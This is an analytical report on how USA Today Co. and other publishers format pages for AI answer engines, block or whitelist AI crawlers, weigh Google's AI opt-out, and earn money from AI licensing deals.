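Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, told Digiday that markdown uses fewer tokens, which lets AI systems take in more of an article. Supporters also expect bots to make fewer mistakes with a clean page, and some research on how models read web pages supports part of this argument.

That research began with *HtmlRAG* (2025), in which Jiejun Tan and colleagues argued for the opposite policy. They said a retrieval system should give its model HTML instead of plain text, because plain text loses the structure of the page. *PIXELRAG* (2026) found that search worked about as well with raw HTML as with plain text, but the tags took up space needed for the content, and accuracy on one standard set of questions fell by 29.4 percentage points. This doesn't refute Tan and colleagues, since systems like theirs prune the HTML before the model reads it.

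Markdown largely avoids both problems. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) tested a system that detects fraudulent websites and found that it performed almost equally well with HTML and markdown, and slightly worse with plain text. For tables, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found that markdown used 8–17% fewer tokens than HTML at similar accuracy. HTML's disadvantage may also shrink as models improve. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models did better at web tasks with full HTML than with a compact outline of the page, while weaker models did worse. These experiments all measured how well models performed tasks, not whether they cited the pages.

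Skeptics reply that AI companies worked out how to read ordinary web pages long ago. John Mueller of Google has pointed out that language models have learned from such pages since the beginning. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) also provides direct evidence that pages are often converted to markdown without the publisher's help. It kept 1,750 page texts that a commercial search service had returned to an AI agent, and 93.2% of them contained markdown-style headings. If an answer engine uses a service like this, a publisher's own markdown can help only if it is more accurate than the service's version.

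Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, an analytics firm, compared markdown to Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), a format for stripped-down pages that Google promoted to make the web faster on phones. Publishers built second versions of their sites in AMP and later gave them up. "The web just kind of caught up," McKenzie told Digiday. If anything, publishers had more reason to adopt AMP, because Google for years reserved prominent places in its mobile news results for AMP pages and offers no such placement for markdown.

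### Experiments with markdown

In May, Google (2026) said in a guide to appearing in its AI search features that site owners don't need markdown or other special files, because Search doesn't use them. AI Overviews draw on pages from the ordinary search index. In June, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), the company added that such files neither help nor harm a site's ranking. Outsiders can't inspect Google's systems, but the company has little reason to mislead publishers about this. Markdown therefore shouldn't increase citations in AI Overviews, although it may matter in other products.

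Promptwatch's widely cited *Markdown Doesn't Matter in AI Search (Yet)* cannot show whether reformatted pages are cited more often. It covers 1,665,674 citations from one week in ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and AI Overviews. About 830 of them, or 0.05%, pointed to addresses ending in ".md", the usual ending for markdown files. Promptwatch, which sells GEO tools, concluded that markdown does not influence citations. But it did not compare this share with the share of web pages that exist as markdown files. If that share were 0.01%, answer engines would be citing markdown files five times as often as expected from their share of web pages. Promptwatch would also count a citation as HTML if ChatGPT had read a markdown version served through content negotiation, because the page keeps its ordinary address.

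Profound, another GEO vendor, ran a better test, in which it randomly divided 381 pages on six websites into two groups. It served AI bots markdown for 192 pages and HTML for the other 189, while human visitors always saw HTML. Over three weeks in January and February 2026, the median markdown page received one more bot visit than the median HTML page. Markdown pages averaged 16% more visits, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The markdown group had already been 12% ahead in the days before Profound served any markdown.

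The test could reliably detect only increases above 40%, so it rules out a large effect but not a smaller, useful one. It also counted visits instead of citations. The most relevant bot, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages to answer users' questions. It visited markdown pages about 20% more often, but this difference was not significant either. Neither Profound nor Promptwatch had an obvious commercial reason to prefer a negative result.

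Like Suganthan, other site owners have found that few bots ask for markdown. Search Engine Journal reports that only search optimization tools fetched the markdown files on Mueller's test sites. *Markdown, llms.txt and AI crawlers*, published on dri.es, reports that when one site offered both formats, bots fetched both, which increased crawler traffic by about 7%. Amazon's bot took markdown for 10.9% of its requests. Promptwatch sees growing demand from coding agents, but they fetch software documentation, and a newspaper has little to offer them.

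Ramp, a company that sells software for managing business spending, tested three formats on about 50 of its own pages over five weeks. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes Ramp's account, markdown did far better than structured data or stripped HTML, and citations peaked at 33 a day. But 50 pages is a small sample for three formats, and Ramp was testing marketing offers aimed at AI agents, which are very different from local news. The result is a good reason to run a larger test, but not to expect the same gain at a newspaper.

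### Structured data and page layout

There is more evidence on metadata and story formats. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 468,037 citations over 90 days from 158,099 answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about home internet service and business software. They gathered the answers with their own monitoring platform, so they have some stake in the field, but they released their data and code.

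They examined several practices that GEO consultants recommend, including blocks of frequently asked questions (FAQs) and schema.org markup, the standard vocabulary for structured data. They first compared pages across all websites, then compared each page only with others on the same site, which removes the advantage of a popular site. The table gives their results for home internet service.

| Feature of the page | Citations, compared across websites | Citations, compared within a website |
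|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All the differences between websites were statistically significant, and none of the differences within websites were. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Popular sites evidently use FAQ blocks more, so anyone who simply compares pages will credit the FAQ block with citations that are due to the site's popularity. Many claims by GEO vendors rest on comparisons that cannot rule out this mistake.

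Citations were much more consistently associated with how closely a page matched the question. Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions (a moderate difference) had 15.5% more citations. A similar difference in how closely the title matched was associated with 14.1% more citations, though the title made no difference for ChatGPT alone. This gives some support to modular stories, because their self-contained paragraphs are more likely to match a question.

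Together, the page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, while retrieval explained 32%. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions through OpenAI's programming interface, which lists the pages each search returned, and every page ChatGPT cited was on that list. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages for a typical question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

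The study is observational, so pages with well-matched paragraphs may differ in other ways. It also used small, inexpensive models. The results may not hold for news, because a story about last night's council meeting has few competitors and soon goes out of date.

Selvam and Ghosh changed the layout themselves. They recorded web searches by an agent running GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of pages in which both supported the same fact. For one page in each pair, they had a model write a prose version and a structured version with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. They then replayed the conversation with one version or the other, leaving the rest unchanged.

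The structured version of a page received 0.50 more citations per answer. The agent's chance of citing the page at all rose by 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.4-point loss to a 10.4-point gain. Structure thus brought extra citations mainly to pages the agent was citing anyway, and a second citation in the same answer probably adds little value for a publisher. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. A test that changed only the line breaks found a positive effect in the full set and a negative one in a repeated subset.

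Other experiments changed more than one thing at once. *Structured Linked Data as a Memory Layer for Agent-Orchestrated Retrieval* (2026) reports a 29.6% gain in answer accuracy from pages with structured data, but these pages also had additional links and instructions for AI agents. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a system that edits a page's HTML achieved a citation rate of 67.19%, 21.2 percentage points higher than a different system that rewrites only the text. The gap may reflect the quality of each system's edits as much as the HTML.

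The claims for llms.txt, a file that lists a site's most useful pages for AI systems, are weaker. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, advertises 30–50% more citations within 30 days for pages listed in such a file. It reports no control group, so the increase could come from the general growth of AI search. Seer Interactive, an agency that also sells GEO services, tried question-and-answer layouts on three pages and called the early results promising, but acknowledged seasonal swings in traffic. In its guide, Google advises site owners to ignore llms.txt and says they need not break articles into small pieces for AI. It requires no special schema.org markup for AI features, but still recommends structured data for ordinary search.

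### What USA Today Co. can measure

The company says it monitors AI impressions, referral traffic and citations in AI Overviews. Each can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to format.

An AI impression is an appearance of the publisher's material in an AI product. Impressions increase when Google shows more AI Overviews, even if the page hasn't changed. They also don't measure whether the reader noticed the source or whether the answer reported the story correctly. Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, already counted impressions in AI features and added clicks in December 2026. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) compared two periods on several websites. AI impressions rose on every site, but the share that led to a click fell on most of them.

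Citations in AI Overviews are a poor test of markdown because Google ignores it, though new headlines or modular stories could still affect them. But the cited pages change quickly. Martinez mentions a study by Kirsten and colleagues in which only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews were the same two months later, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Wilson-Beales also notes that an Overview can contain a box of news headlines, and that Google doesn't say whether its AI reports include clicks on those, so a newspaper could mistake a click on an ordinary headline for the result of a citation.

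Referral traffic is closer to revenue, but there is very little of it. AI apps supplied 0.16% of external referrals to North American sites and 0.05% in Europe in the first half of 2026, according to TollBit figures published by Digiday. At the North American rate, a site with a million external referrals would get 1,600 from AI apps, and a 20% improvement would add 320. Referral counts also exclude people who read the AI app's answer without clicking.

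Growth in AI use can be mistaken for an effect of reformatting. Watanabe and Nakayashiki, whose study Martinez also reviews, found that referrals from ChatGPT to a website increased 5.7-fold after its owner optimized some of the pages, but referrals to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold. After accounting for this growth, they estimated that the changes multiplied referrals by 1.82, though they could not rule out chance in a cautious check.

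Until recently, publishers had little information about clicks from ChatGPT. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which one of the most successful pages had 610,775 link impressions and 4,238 clicks, a rate of 0.69%. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI opened a test version of its Business Hub. *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that a business that verifies its identity can see how often ChatGPT mentions it, how many people click through to its site and which topics led to citations. OpenAI built the hub for businesses in general, and publishers get the same kind of data as shops.

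The hub does not disclose users' prompts. *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example with 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days, or about one click for every 29 mentions. This rate looks higher than the one in the leaked file, but a mention is not the same as a link impression. With only 24 clicks a month, a business would also need a long time to distinguish the effect of a better page format from chance.

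Licensing complicates before-and-after comparisons further. In June 2026, news pages from publishers with OpenAI licenses averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations, compared with 6.9 for other publishers' pages. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, attributes the figures to Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, two companies that sell visibility tools. OpenAI may have chosen publishers that it would have cited often anyway, so the license may not explain the difference. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, reports no difference between licensed and unlicensed sites at the indexing stage. If USA Today Co. signs a license while it is changing its pages, a later rise in citations will not be enough to tell which of the two caused it.

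### A test that would settle it

A publisher could test whether reformatted pages are cited more often by assigning formats at random. For each new article, software would choose whether AI bots received markdown or ordinary HTML, with the same wording and at the same address. Researchers would ask several answer engines the same set of questions every day and record whether each engine retrieved and cited the article. They would check server logs to confirm which version each engine's bot had fetched. Because the assignment was random, a new license or a surge in AI use would affect both groups of articles equally.

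The test would have to be large. As an illustration, suppose that engines cite HTML articles in 2.0% of observations and markdown articles in 2.4%, where an observation is one question put once to one engine about one article. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of observations in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.024 × 0.976) / (0.024 − 0.020)² ≈ 21,000

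This formula assumes that the observations are independent, but the results of ten questions about the same article are not. If those results had a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would have to multiply the total by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, and would need about 40,000 observations in each group, from 4,000 articles. Answer engines also vary between runs. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical trials, the result (cited or not cited) changed in 15% of cases. This randomness makes any small test unreliable, though the formula already allows for it.

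Articles from the same company can also compete with each other for citations. If ChatGPT cited the markdown story about the bridge instead of the HTML story about the same council meeting, the test would favor markdown even though the company had gained no citations overall. The researchers could avoid this by assigning whole towns or subjects to one format, but they would need even more articles. Testing metadata and modular stories would require separate groups, and editors would have to write two versions of the same news for the modular test.

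USA Today Co. probably publishes enough articles for such a test, but it could run it only on answer engines whose bots it admits.

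## Blocking most bots and admitting the paying ones

Like The Atlantic, People Inc., Reuters and Time, USA Today Co. blocks AI bots by default and admits only those it has approved, according to Digiday. Blocking helps to sell licenses because it makes unlicensed copies slower and more expensive to get. Making pages easier for machines to read also helps, because it makes licensed copies more useful.

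Critics of markdown think it undermines the blocking. They doubt that an AI company will pay for content it can get for free, according to Digiday. Ed Zyszkowski, whose company Personal Digital Spaces launched a licensing protocol for publishers in May, told Digiday that a publisher that offers markdown to an AI company has "lost control" of its information.

Publishers can reply that they send markdown only to bots on a whitelist, the list of bots a site admits while blocking all others. Time redirects its approved bots to markdown this way. But the restriction works only if the server checks who is making each request. Content negotiation lets any program request markdown, and if the markdown copy has its own address, anyone who guesses it can download the copy unless the server checks there too.

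Even a perfect check would protect only the markdown. The same words are in the public HTML page, which a scraper (a program that copies pages, often without permission) can convert with its own software. Restricting the markdown therefore does little to protect free articles. Subscriber-only articles are different because their markdown may contain text that the public page does not.

Zyszkowski's objection applies more strongly to the bots that a publisher admits. Once a licensee has downloaded an article, the whitelist has no further effect, and only the contract limits how the licensee uses the article. Chiles spoke of "approved relationships", but the company has not said whether the owner of every admitted bot pays.

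The value of the whitelist depends mostly on how well the company can keep unapproved bots away from its ordinary pages.

### From a request to a refusal

The oldest control is robots.txt, a public text file in which a site lists the parts that each crawler may visit. The invented Harlan Falls Courier could publish this one:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
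Disallow: /
```

The first group permits Google's crawler and OpenAI's search bot to visit every page. The asterisk stands for all other bots, which may not visit any. This file would also turn away Microsoft's Bing, so a publisher with a whitelist has to include the ordinary search engines it wants to admit. The file is only a request, and a bot can ignore it and download the pages anyway.

A server can go further and refuse requests from specific bots. Every request includes a line called the user agent, where the browser or bot identifies itself. The sender writes this line, so a scraper can put "OAI-SearchBot" there to get past a whitelist, or copy the line that Chrome sends and pass for a reader.

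The server therefore has to check whether the bot's stated name is true. Many operators publish the internet addresses their bots use, and the server can compare each request with the list. For Google's crawler, it can also look up which domain an address belongs to, then confirm that the domain leads back to the same address. In a newer method, the bot signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, and the server uses a public key to check the signature, which an impostor can't forge. None of these checks catches a scraper that claims to be a person using Chrome, because there is no list of readers to compare it with.

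Finally, the content delivery network can refuse a bot's request before it reaches the publisher's servers. The bot then receives an error message instead of the article, whether or not its owner respects robots.txt. To find bots that pose as browsers, the network checks for signs of automation, such as hundreds of page requests a minute or a supposed browser that cannot run ordinary scripts. These signs can mislead, so a filter strict enough to stop most scrapers will also block some readers, which gives a newspaper that earns money from advertising good reason to be lenient.

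### What the 99% figure counts

Chiles's August figure of about 99% covers only AI bots that name themselves in the user agent. According to reports in February, Reed had said the company blocked more than 99% of verified and unverified bots, excluding Google. "Verified" usually means that the network has confirmed a bot's identity. Reed's figure therefore seems to cover more kinds of bot than Chiles's, so the two do not show a trend.

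Neither executive is known to have said whether the percentage refers to bots or to their requests, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose that 200 named AI bots send the Courier a million requests in a day, and it admits two of the bots. It has blocked 99% of the bots, but if those two sent 300,000 of the requests, it has blocked only 70% of the requests. If disguised bots send another million requests that day and all of them get through, the Courier has blocked 700,000 of two million requests, or 35%.

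Reed's "unverified" category may include some disguised bots, but not those that the company's software classified as readers. Leaving out Google also excludes a company that uses news in both search and AI products.

The 99% figure also doesn't measure how much of the company's journalism reaches AI companies by other routes. A commercial search service can supply a page's text without a visit from the AI company's own bot, as one did in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment. Old collections also still contain copies made before the company began blocking. At most, the figure shows that the company enforces its policy against bots that identify themselves accurately. That is still useful in a negotiation, because a large AI company that wants to crawl openly will need permission.

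### Crawlers that pose as readers

Stealth crawlers are crawlers that hide their identity or purpose. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* explains that they may imitate Chrome or connect through residential internet addresses, which makes them look like people reading at home. Some belong to middlemen that collect pages and resell the text, so a publisher that catches one may still not know which AI company gets the article.

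Lindsay Van Kirk, senior vice president of innovation at People Inc., said the publisher had found its content in applications whose owners had no agreement with it. She said that when other methods fail, most of the unauthorized scrapers use home proxy networks, which route requests through household connections.

Measurements suggest that scraping is growing quickly. Human Security, which sells bot protection, found that traffic from AI scrapers grew 597% between January and December 2025. It also found that scraping attacks affected nearly 20% of site traffic at the median organization, almost double the 2022 level. TollBit counted one AI scrape for every 33 human visits on European sites in the first half of 2026, and the median European site received four times as much AI scraping as the median North American one. Both companies profit from concern about bots. Their figures also include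 only the bots they detect, so better detection could explain some of the increase, and the best-disguised crawlers would be missing.

Van Kirk said "friction is really the goal" of blocking, even if it doesn't stop every scraper. When People Inc. began to block all bots by default, the number of user agents it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000, and it was turning away tens of millions of scrapes a day. She said the policy delays most scrapers by two seconds, and any scraper forced to use a home proxy network has to pay for it.

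The argument is sound for retrieval, because an answer engine has a user waiting. TollBit claims to deliver a licensed article in a quarter of a second, so a two-second delay makes scraping noticeably worse. A developer gathering training data can collect the articles over weeks and will hardly notice two seconds. It still has to pay proxy fees, but if scraping an article costs a tenth of a cent, it has little reason to pay much more than that for a license unless it also values legal safety, better data or a steady supply.

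Publishers want legal protection from unwanted crawlers. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which would require crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to news sites. It would also forbid stealth crawlers from burdening a site's operation or causing it economic harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. The state attorney general could sue, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Despite Bloomberg's headline, the bill still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and Digiday reported in August that she had not yet signed it.

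In July, three members of Congress introduced a bill that applies beyond news. Rep. Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) counts a bot as stealthy if it does not give a "valid and accurate user-agent string" or does not disclose its specific purpose. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the law through civil penalties, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), the bill's lead Democratic sponsor.

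These laws could make the whitelist much more effective, because a crawler that gives its true name is easy to block. The media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein says licensing talks stall because publishers cannot prove who took what, or how much. But someone still has to find the operator before suing, which is hard when requests pass through household connections and resellers, some of them probably abroad. The laws would most affect established companies with a reputation and assets to lose.

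The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes such bills. It argues that anonymous crawling makes investigative reporting, academic research and cybersecurity work possible. For example, a reporter who collects prices from a company's website may learn less if the company knows a newspaper is looking. An exemption for research and journalism could answer part of this objection, though a commercial scraper might claim to be doing research.

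### Google

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks it to stay out of the summaries also gives up its place in search. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., told investors in August, "If we were to turn off AI, we would turn off search."

Google was already testing an alternative, a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and similar features in Discover. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced the test in Britain on June 3, 2026, the same day that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI features. Google said it would not use the choice to rank ordinary results. By August 31 it was extending the setting worldwide, according to *Google Search Console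 AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026).

The setting does not stop Google from training on the site's pages. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains that to stop the training, a publisher has to block Google-Extended, a separate name in robots.txt that also controls whether the Gemini app can base its answers on the pages. The table compares the choices.

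| Publisher's choice | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training of future Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out in Search Console | Site stays in | Site drops out | Not affected |
| Refuse Google-Extended | Site stays in | Site stays in | Refused |
| Block Googlebot | Site drops out | Site drops out | Googlebot collects no new pages |

If a publisher opts out, Google can still show a summary based on other sites, and the publisher loses its link in it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links in the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. Based on the experiment, ProMarket concludes that a publisher will probably get little traffic from a page with a summary, whether it opts out or not.

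One site's experience suggests a larger loss. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to estimate how many clicks the features had been sending it. Clicks on its regular listings may also have risen after it opted out. A single site is weak evidence for a newspaper group. News publishers also face a further risk specific to them. An analyst quoted in Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* expects the opt-out to remove publishers from the box of news headlines in some AI Overviews, though Google has not confirmed this.

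The effect also depends on whether other publishers have the same story. If USA Today withheld its report on a presidential speech, Google could summarize dozens of others, but it would have little to draw on if the Courier withheld the only report on the Mill Street bridge. A reader might then have to visit the Courier. USA Today Co.'s local titles probably have more such stories than its national one. But a title cannot yet withhold only its exclusives, because the setting does not work page by page. The CMA has given Google until March 3, 2027, to provide page-level control.

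Many publishers have waited for better data before deciding whether to use Google's AI opt-out. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google had until December 3 to give British publishers figures on clicks, and that the Daily Mail was among those waiting for them. With those figures, USA Today Co. could run a careful trial by opting out a few Newsquest titles and comparing their traffic with that of similar titles that stayed in. It is well placed to do this because about 51 million of its monthly visitors in the second quarter came to its British sites.

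Reed has talked about the more drastic step of blocking Google's crawler altogether, and told The Wall Street Journal in late July that it was time to take a stand. On the August call, he estimated nine to 15 months, or between May and November 2027. He hoped first to negotiate a license under which the company's work would appear in both ordinary results and AI summaries. But he said the company would block the crawler if Google would not agree to a deal otherwise, according to PPC Land.

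People Inc. considered the same choice and decided to wait. In July, Vogel said that blocking Google was "100% on the table", but in August he told investors that the company was "clearly not turning this off now" (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’*). Google search still supplied about 21% of traffic to the company's 19 core brands, down from 25% a quarter earlier.

Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* reports that $125 million of the company's second-quarter digital revenue, or 43%, did not depend on website visits. The other 57%, about $166 million, did. If visits from Google earned as much as other visits, 21% of that would be about $35 million a quarter. Blocking Google could lose the company less than this, since some readers would come directly instead and search visitors may view fewer pages. Even if the loss were half as large, Google would have to offer a very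 large license fee to make the block worthwhile.

USA Today Co. has not published the share of its traffic that comes from Google, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for it. Reed says search brings in little revenue, which would make his threat more credible than Vogel's. But search brought about 63 million page views to the company's World Cup coverage, an example of the traffic it would give up. Google could also replace most of the company's national coverage with that of competitors. The threat would be stronger if several large publishers blocked Google at about the same time, though each would gain readers by staying while the others left.

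### Cloudflare's new defaults

Cloudflare has made blocking easier for publishers that have no bot policy of their own. On July 1 it announced that, from September 15, 2026, it would block AI training bots by default on pages with ads. PPC Land reported that the default applied to new domains and covered agents as well as training crawlers. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to pay publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer.

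Under the July plan, Cloudflare sorted crawlers into three categories, Search, Agent and Training, and a crawler could belong to more than one. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that a site blocking training crawlers could therefore block Googlebot and disappear from Google.

By the deadline, Cloudflare had introduced a setting that lets crawlers with several uses keep collecting pages for search while disallowing training, as described in its *Have it both ways* (2026). The setting covers crawlers from Apple, Google and Microsoft, which Cloudflare designates "Accountable". Cloudflare also writes each site's choices into that site's robots.txt file and blocks crawlers that are not open about their purposes from sites that disallow training, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

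The new setting relies on the largest search companies' promise to honor a site's request not to train on its content. Google and Apple honor training opt-outs, but Southern (2026) noted in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Bing's support for the robots.txt version was still pending on September 15. The setting does not affect AI Overviews, because they rely on retrieval.

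The defaults change little for USA Today Co., which already blocks more than they do. They may help it indirectly, because AI companies will have fewer free substitutes for licensed news if many smaller sites start out closed to training. That will take time if the defaults apply only to new domains, because most of the web's existing text is on old ones.

### What blocking did to traffic

Blocking AI bots may also reduce a publisher's human readership. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied 30 large news sites, including usatoday.com. They used archived robots.txt files to find the week each site first disallowed an AI crawler. By their count, 24 of the 30 did so, starting in mid-2023.

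They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of blocking = change in visits at sites that blocked − change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked

If visits fell 9% at the first group and 2% at the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 7%. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything common to both groups, such as a slow month for news. The method assumes that without blocking, visits to both groups would have changed in the same way.

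The table gives the results for the six weeks after blocking, converted from the paper's logarithms into percentages.

| Source of traffic data | Estimated change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore figures come from the desktop browsing of a panel of American households, so they help show whether a fall in total traffic reflects fewer human readers or only fewer bots. The estimate is close to the other two, but its interval includes zero, so the evidence for a loss of human readers is suggestive at best.

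Zhao and Berman tested the result in several ways. Before the 24 sites began blocking, their traffic had not been diverging from that of the others. Nineteen of them made no other change to robots.txt around that time, and none of the 24 changed its rules for the major search crawlers. When the researchers assigned the sites random blocking dates, none of 50 trials produced as large a fall.

But only six sites never blocked the bots, so the comparison group is small. A related method that weights the comparison sites to match the blocking ones gave negative estimates in all three datasets, but none was clearly different from zero. In the main analysis, the loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The researchers found no loss among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic.

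The cause is also uncertain. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI products mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks is a short time for that to happen. Blocking a training crawler cannot remove a newspaper from a model that has already been trained, and AI products sent publishers very few readers in 2023. Retrieval could produce the effect faster, but few people used it for news then.

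The study covers only blocks made through robots.txt before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. Blocking at the network level is stricter, and answer engines now have far more users, so the effect today could be larger, though it could be smaller for a publisher that admits the few bots that matter most. The study cannot predict the effect of blocking Googlebot, which would directly cut off visits from search.

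Zhao and Berman acknowledge that a publisher may accept a short-term loss to improve its position in licensing talks. For USA Today Co., a lasting 7% drop from second-quarter digital advertising revenue would be about $5.6 million a quarter. Blocking would pay for itself if it brought in more than that in license fees the company could not have won otherwise.

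## The licensing deals and how AI companies pay

USA Today Co. has announced AI licenses with three companies, all in 2025: Perplexity in July, Microsoft in October and Meta in December. The deals came months before Reed told investors about formatting content for machines, so the company had already found buyers without that work. It has not published the price of any deal, so outsiders can estimate the income only from a line in its accounts that combines AI licensing with older kinds of business.

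### What the company has sold

The Perplexity agreement covers the use of articles from USA Today and the group's local titles in its answers.

In October 2025, Gannett, as USA Today Co. was then called, announced that it was joining the "upcoming launch" of Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace. Publishers there set terms for the use of their material, and companies that build AI products can license it through one system instead of negotiating with each publisher. Microsoft has described payment as depending on use, so joining does not necessarily guarantee a publisher a set sum. Gannett's announcement gave no price, minimum payment or list of titles.

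More is known about the Meta license, which USA Today Co. described as a multi-year agreement that gives Meta new and archival content from USA Today, more than 200 local publications and the USA Today Sports wires. When people ask the Meta AI assistant about the news, it can draw on these titles and link to their articles. USA Today Co. did not specify in the announcement whether Meta may also train models on the content. The inclusion of the archive does not settle this, because an archive is useful both for training and for answering questions about past events. Newsquest's British titles are not on the list, and the company may still be able to sell Meta those rights separately.

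WIRED has also mentioned a deal with Amazon. In April 2026, Reed credited "existing AI agreements, such as with Meta and Microsoft" for first-quarter growth. He did not name Amazon, but "such as" means his list may not be complete.

| Buyer | Date | Content covered | Known use | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | July 2025 | USA Today and local titles | AI answers | Price, length |
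| Microsoft | October 2025 | Not specified | AI products supplied through the marketplace | Price, any guaranteed minimum |
| Meta | December 2025 | New and archival articles, more than 200 local titles, sports wires | Answers in Meta AI, with links | Price, exact length, training rights |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly all terms |

More deals may follow. In April, the company said it was talking to developers of large general-purpose models, start-ups and new licensing platforms. In November, Reed expected to announce at least one and possibly two AI licenses before the end of the year, according to Griffin. OpenAI is an unlikely candidate because USA Today Co. sued it on October 8, according to Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026).

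### What the deals have earned

The company reports its AI licensing income under "digital other" revenue. According to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, this category also includes syndication (selling articles to other outlets) and affiliate income, mostly commissions on purchases readers make through links on the company's sites. The table compares the category's growth in 2026 with the decline in digital advertising.

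| Quarter | Digital other revenue | Gain on a year earlier | Fall in digital advertising on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $33.8 million | $18.8 million | about $2.5 million |
| Q2 2026 | $20.4 million | about $3.4 million | $8.1 million |
| Q3 2026 | $21.3 million | about $4.2 million | about $12.1 million |

The approximate amounts are calculated from the percentage changes that PPC Land and Griffin report. Over the nine months, digital other revenue grew by about $26 million, more than offsetting a fall of about $23 million in digital advertising. But most of that growth came in the first quarter. In the second and third quarters together, digital other revenue grew by less than $8 million, while digital advertising fell by about $20 million.

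Some press coverage has overstated the AI income. The headline of PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co. makes more money from AI than ads in a single quarter* (2026) is contradicted by the article's own figures. Digital advertising brought in $80.9 million that quarter, while the "digital other" revenue category, which includes syndication and affiliate income as well as AI income, brought in only 42% as much.

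The company's accounts allow a rough estimate of its AI licensing revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, before any of the three announced licenses, digital other revenue was about $15 million. If revenue from the older business stayed at that level, AI licensing brought in about $19 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $5 million to $6 million in each of the next two quarters. Comparing the second and third quarters with the same quarters of 2025 gives lower estimates of $3.4 million and $4.2 million. Both sets of estimates could be too low, because affiliate commissions depend on visits and may have fallen with the audience, or too high if syndication grew.

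On these estimates, recent AI income is close to the $5.6 million a quarter that blocking bots might cost the company in advertising. Blocking may therefore have roughly paid for itself in those quarters, if it did cost that much and the licenses depended on it.

AI income is also more volatile than the total suggests. Digital other revenue fell by 40% from the first quarter to the second, and PPC Land's *USA TODAY Co loses 22 million monthly unique visitors in one quarter* (2026) warns publishers that they would be building on a base that moves that much between periods. If $15 million of that revenue was steady older business, the AI part fell by about 70%.

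USA Today Co. had predicted something like this in its first-quarter release, saying it expected the pace of licensing deals to be "lumpy". Accounting rules may also have contributed to the jump. A publisher generally records revenue from an existing archive when the buyer can start using it, but spreads revenue from future articles over the life of the contract. The Meta license covers both. If the company recorded a large archive payment in the first quarter, the second and third quarters are a better guide to its regular AI income.

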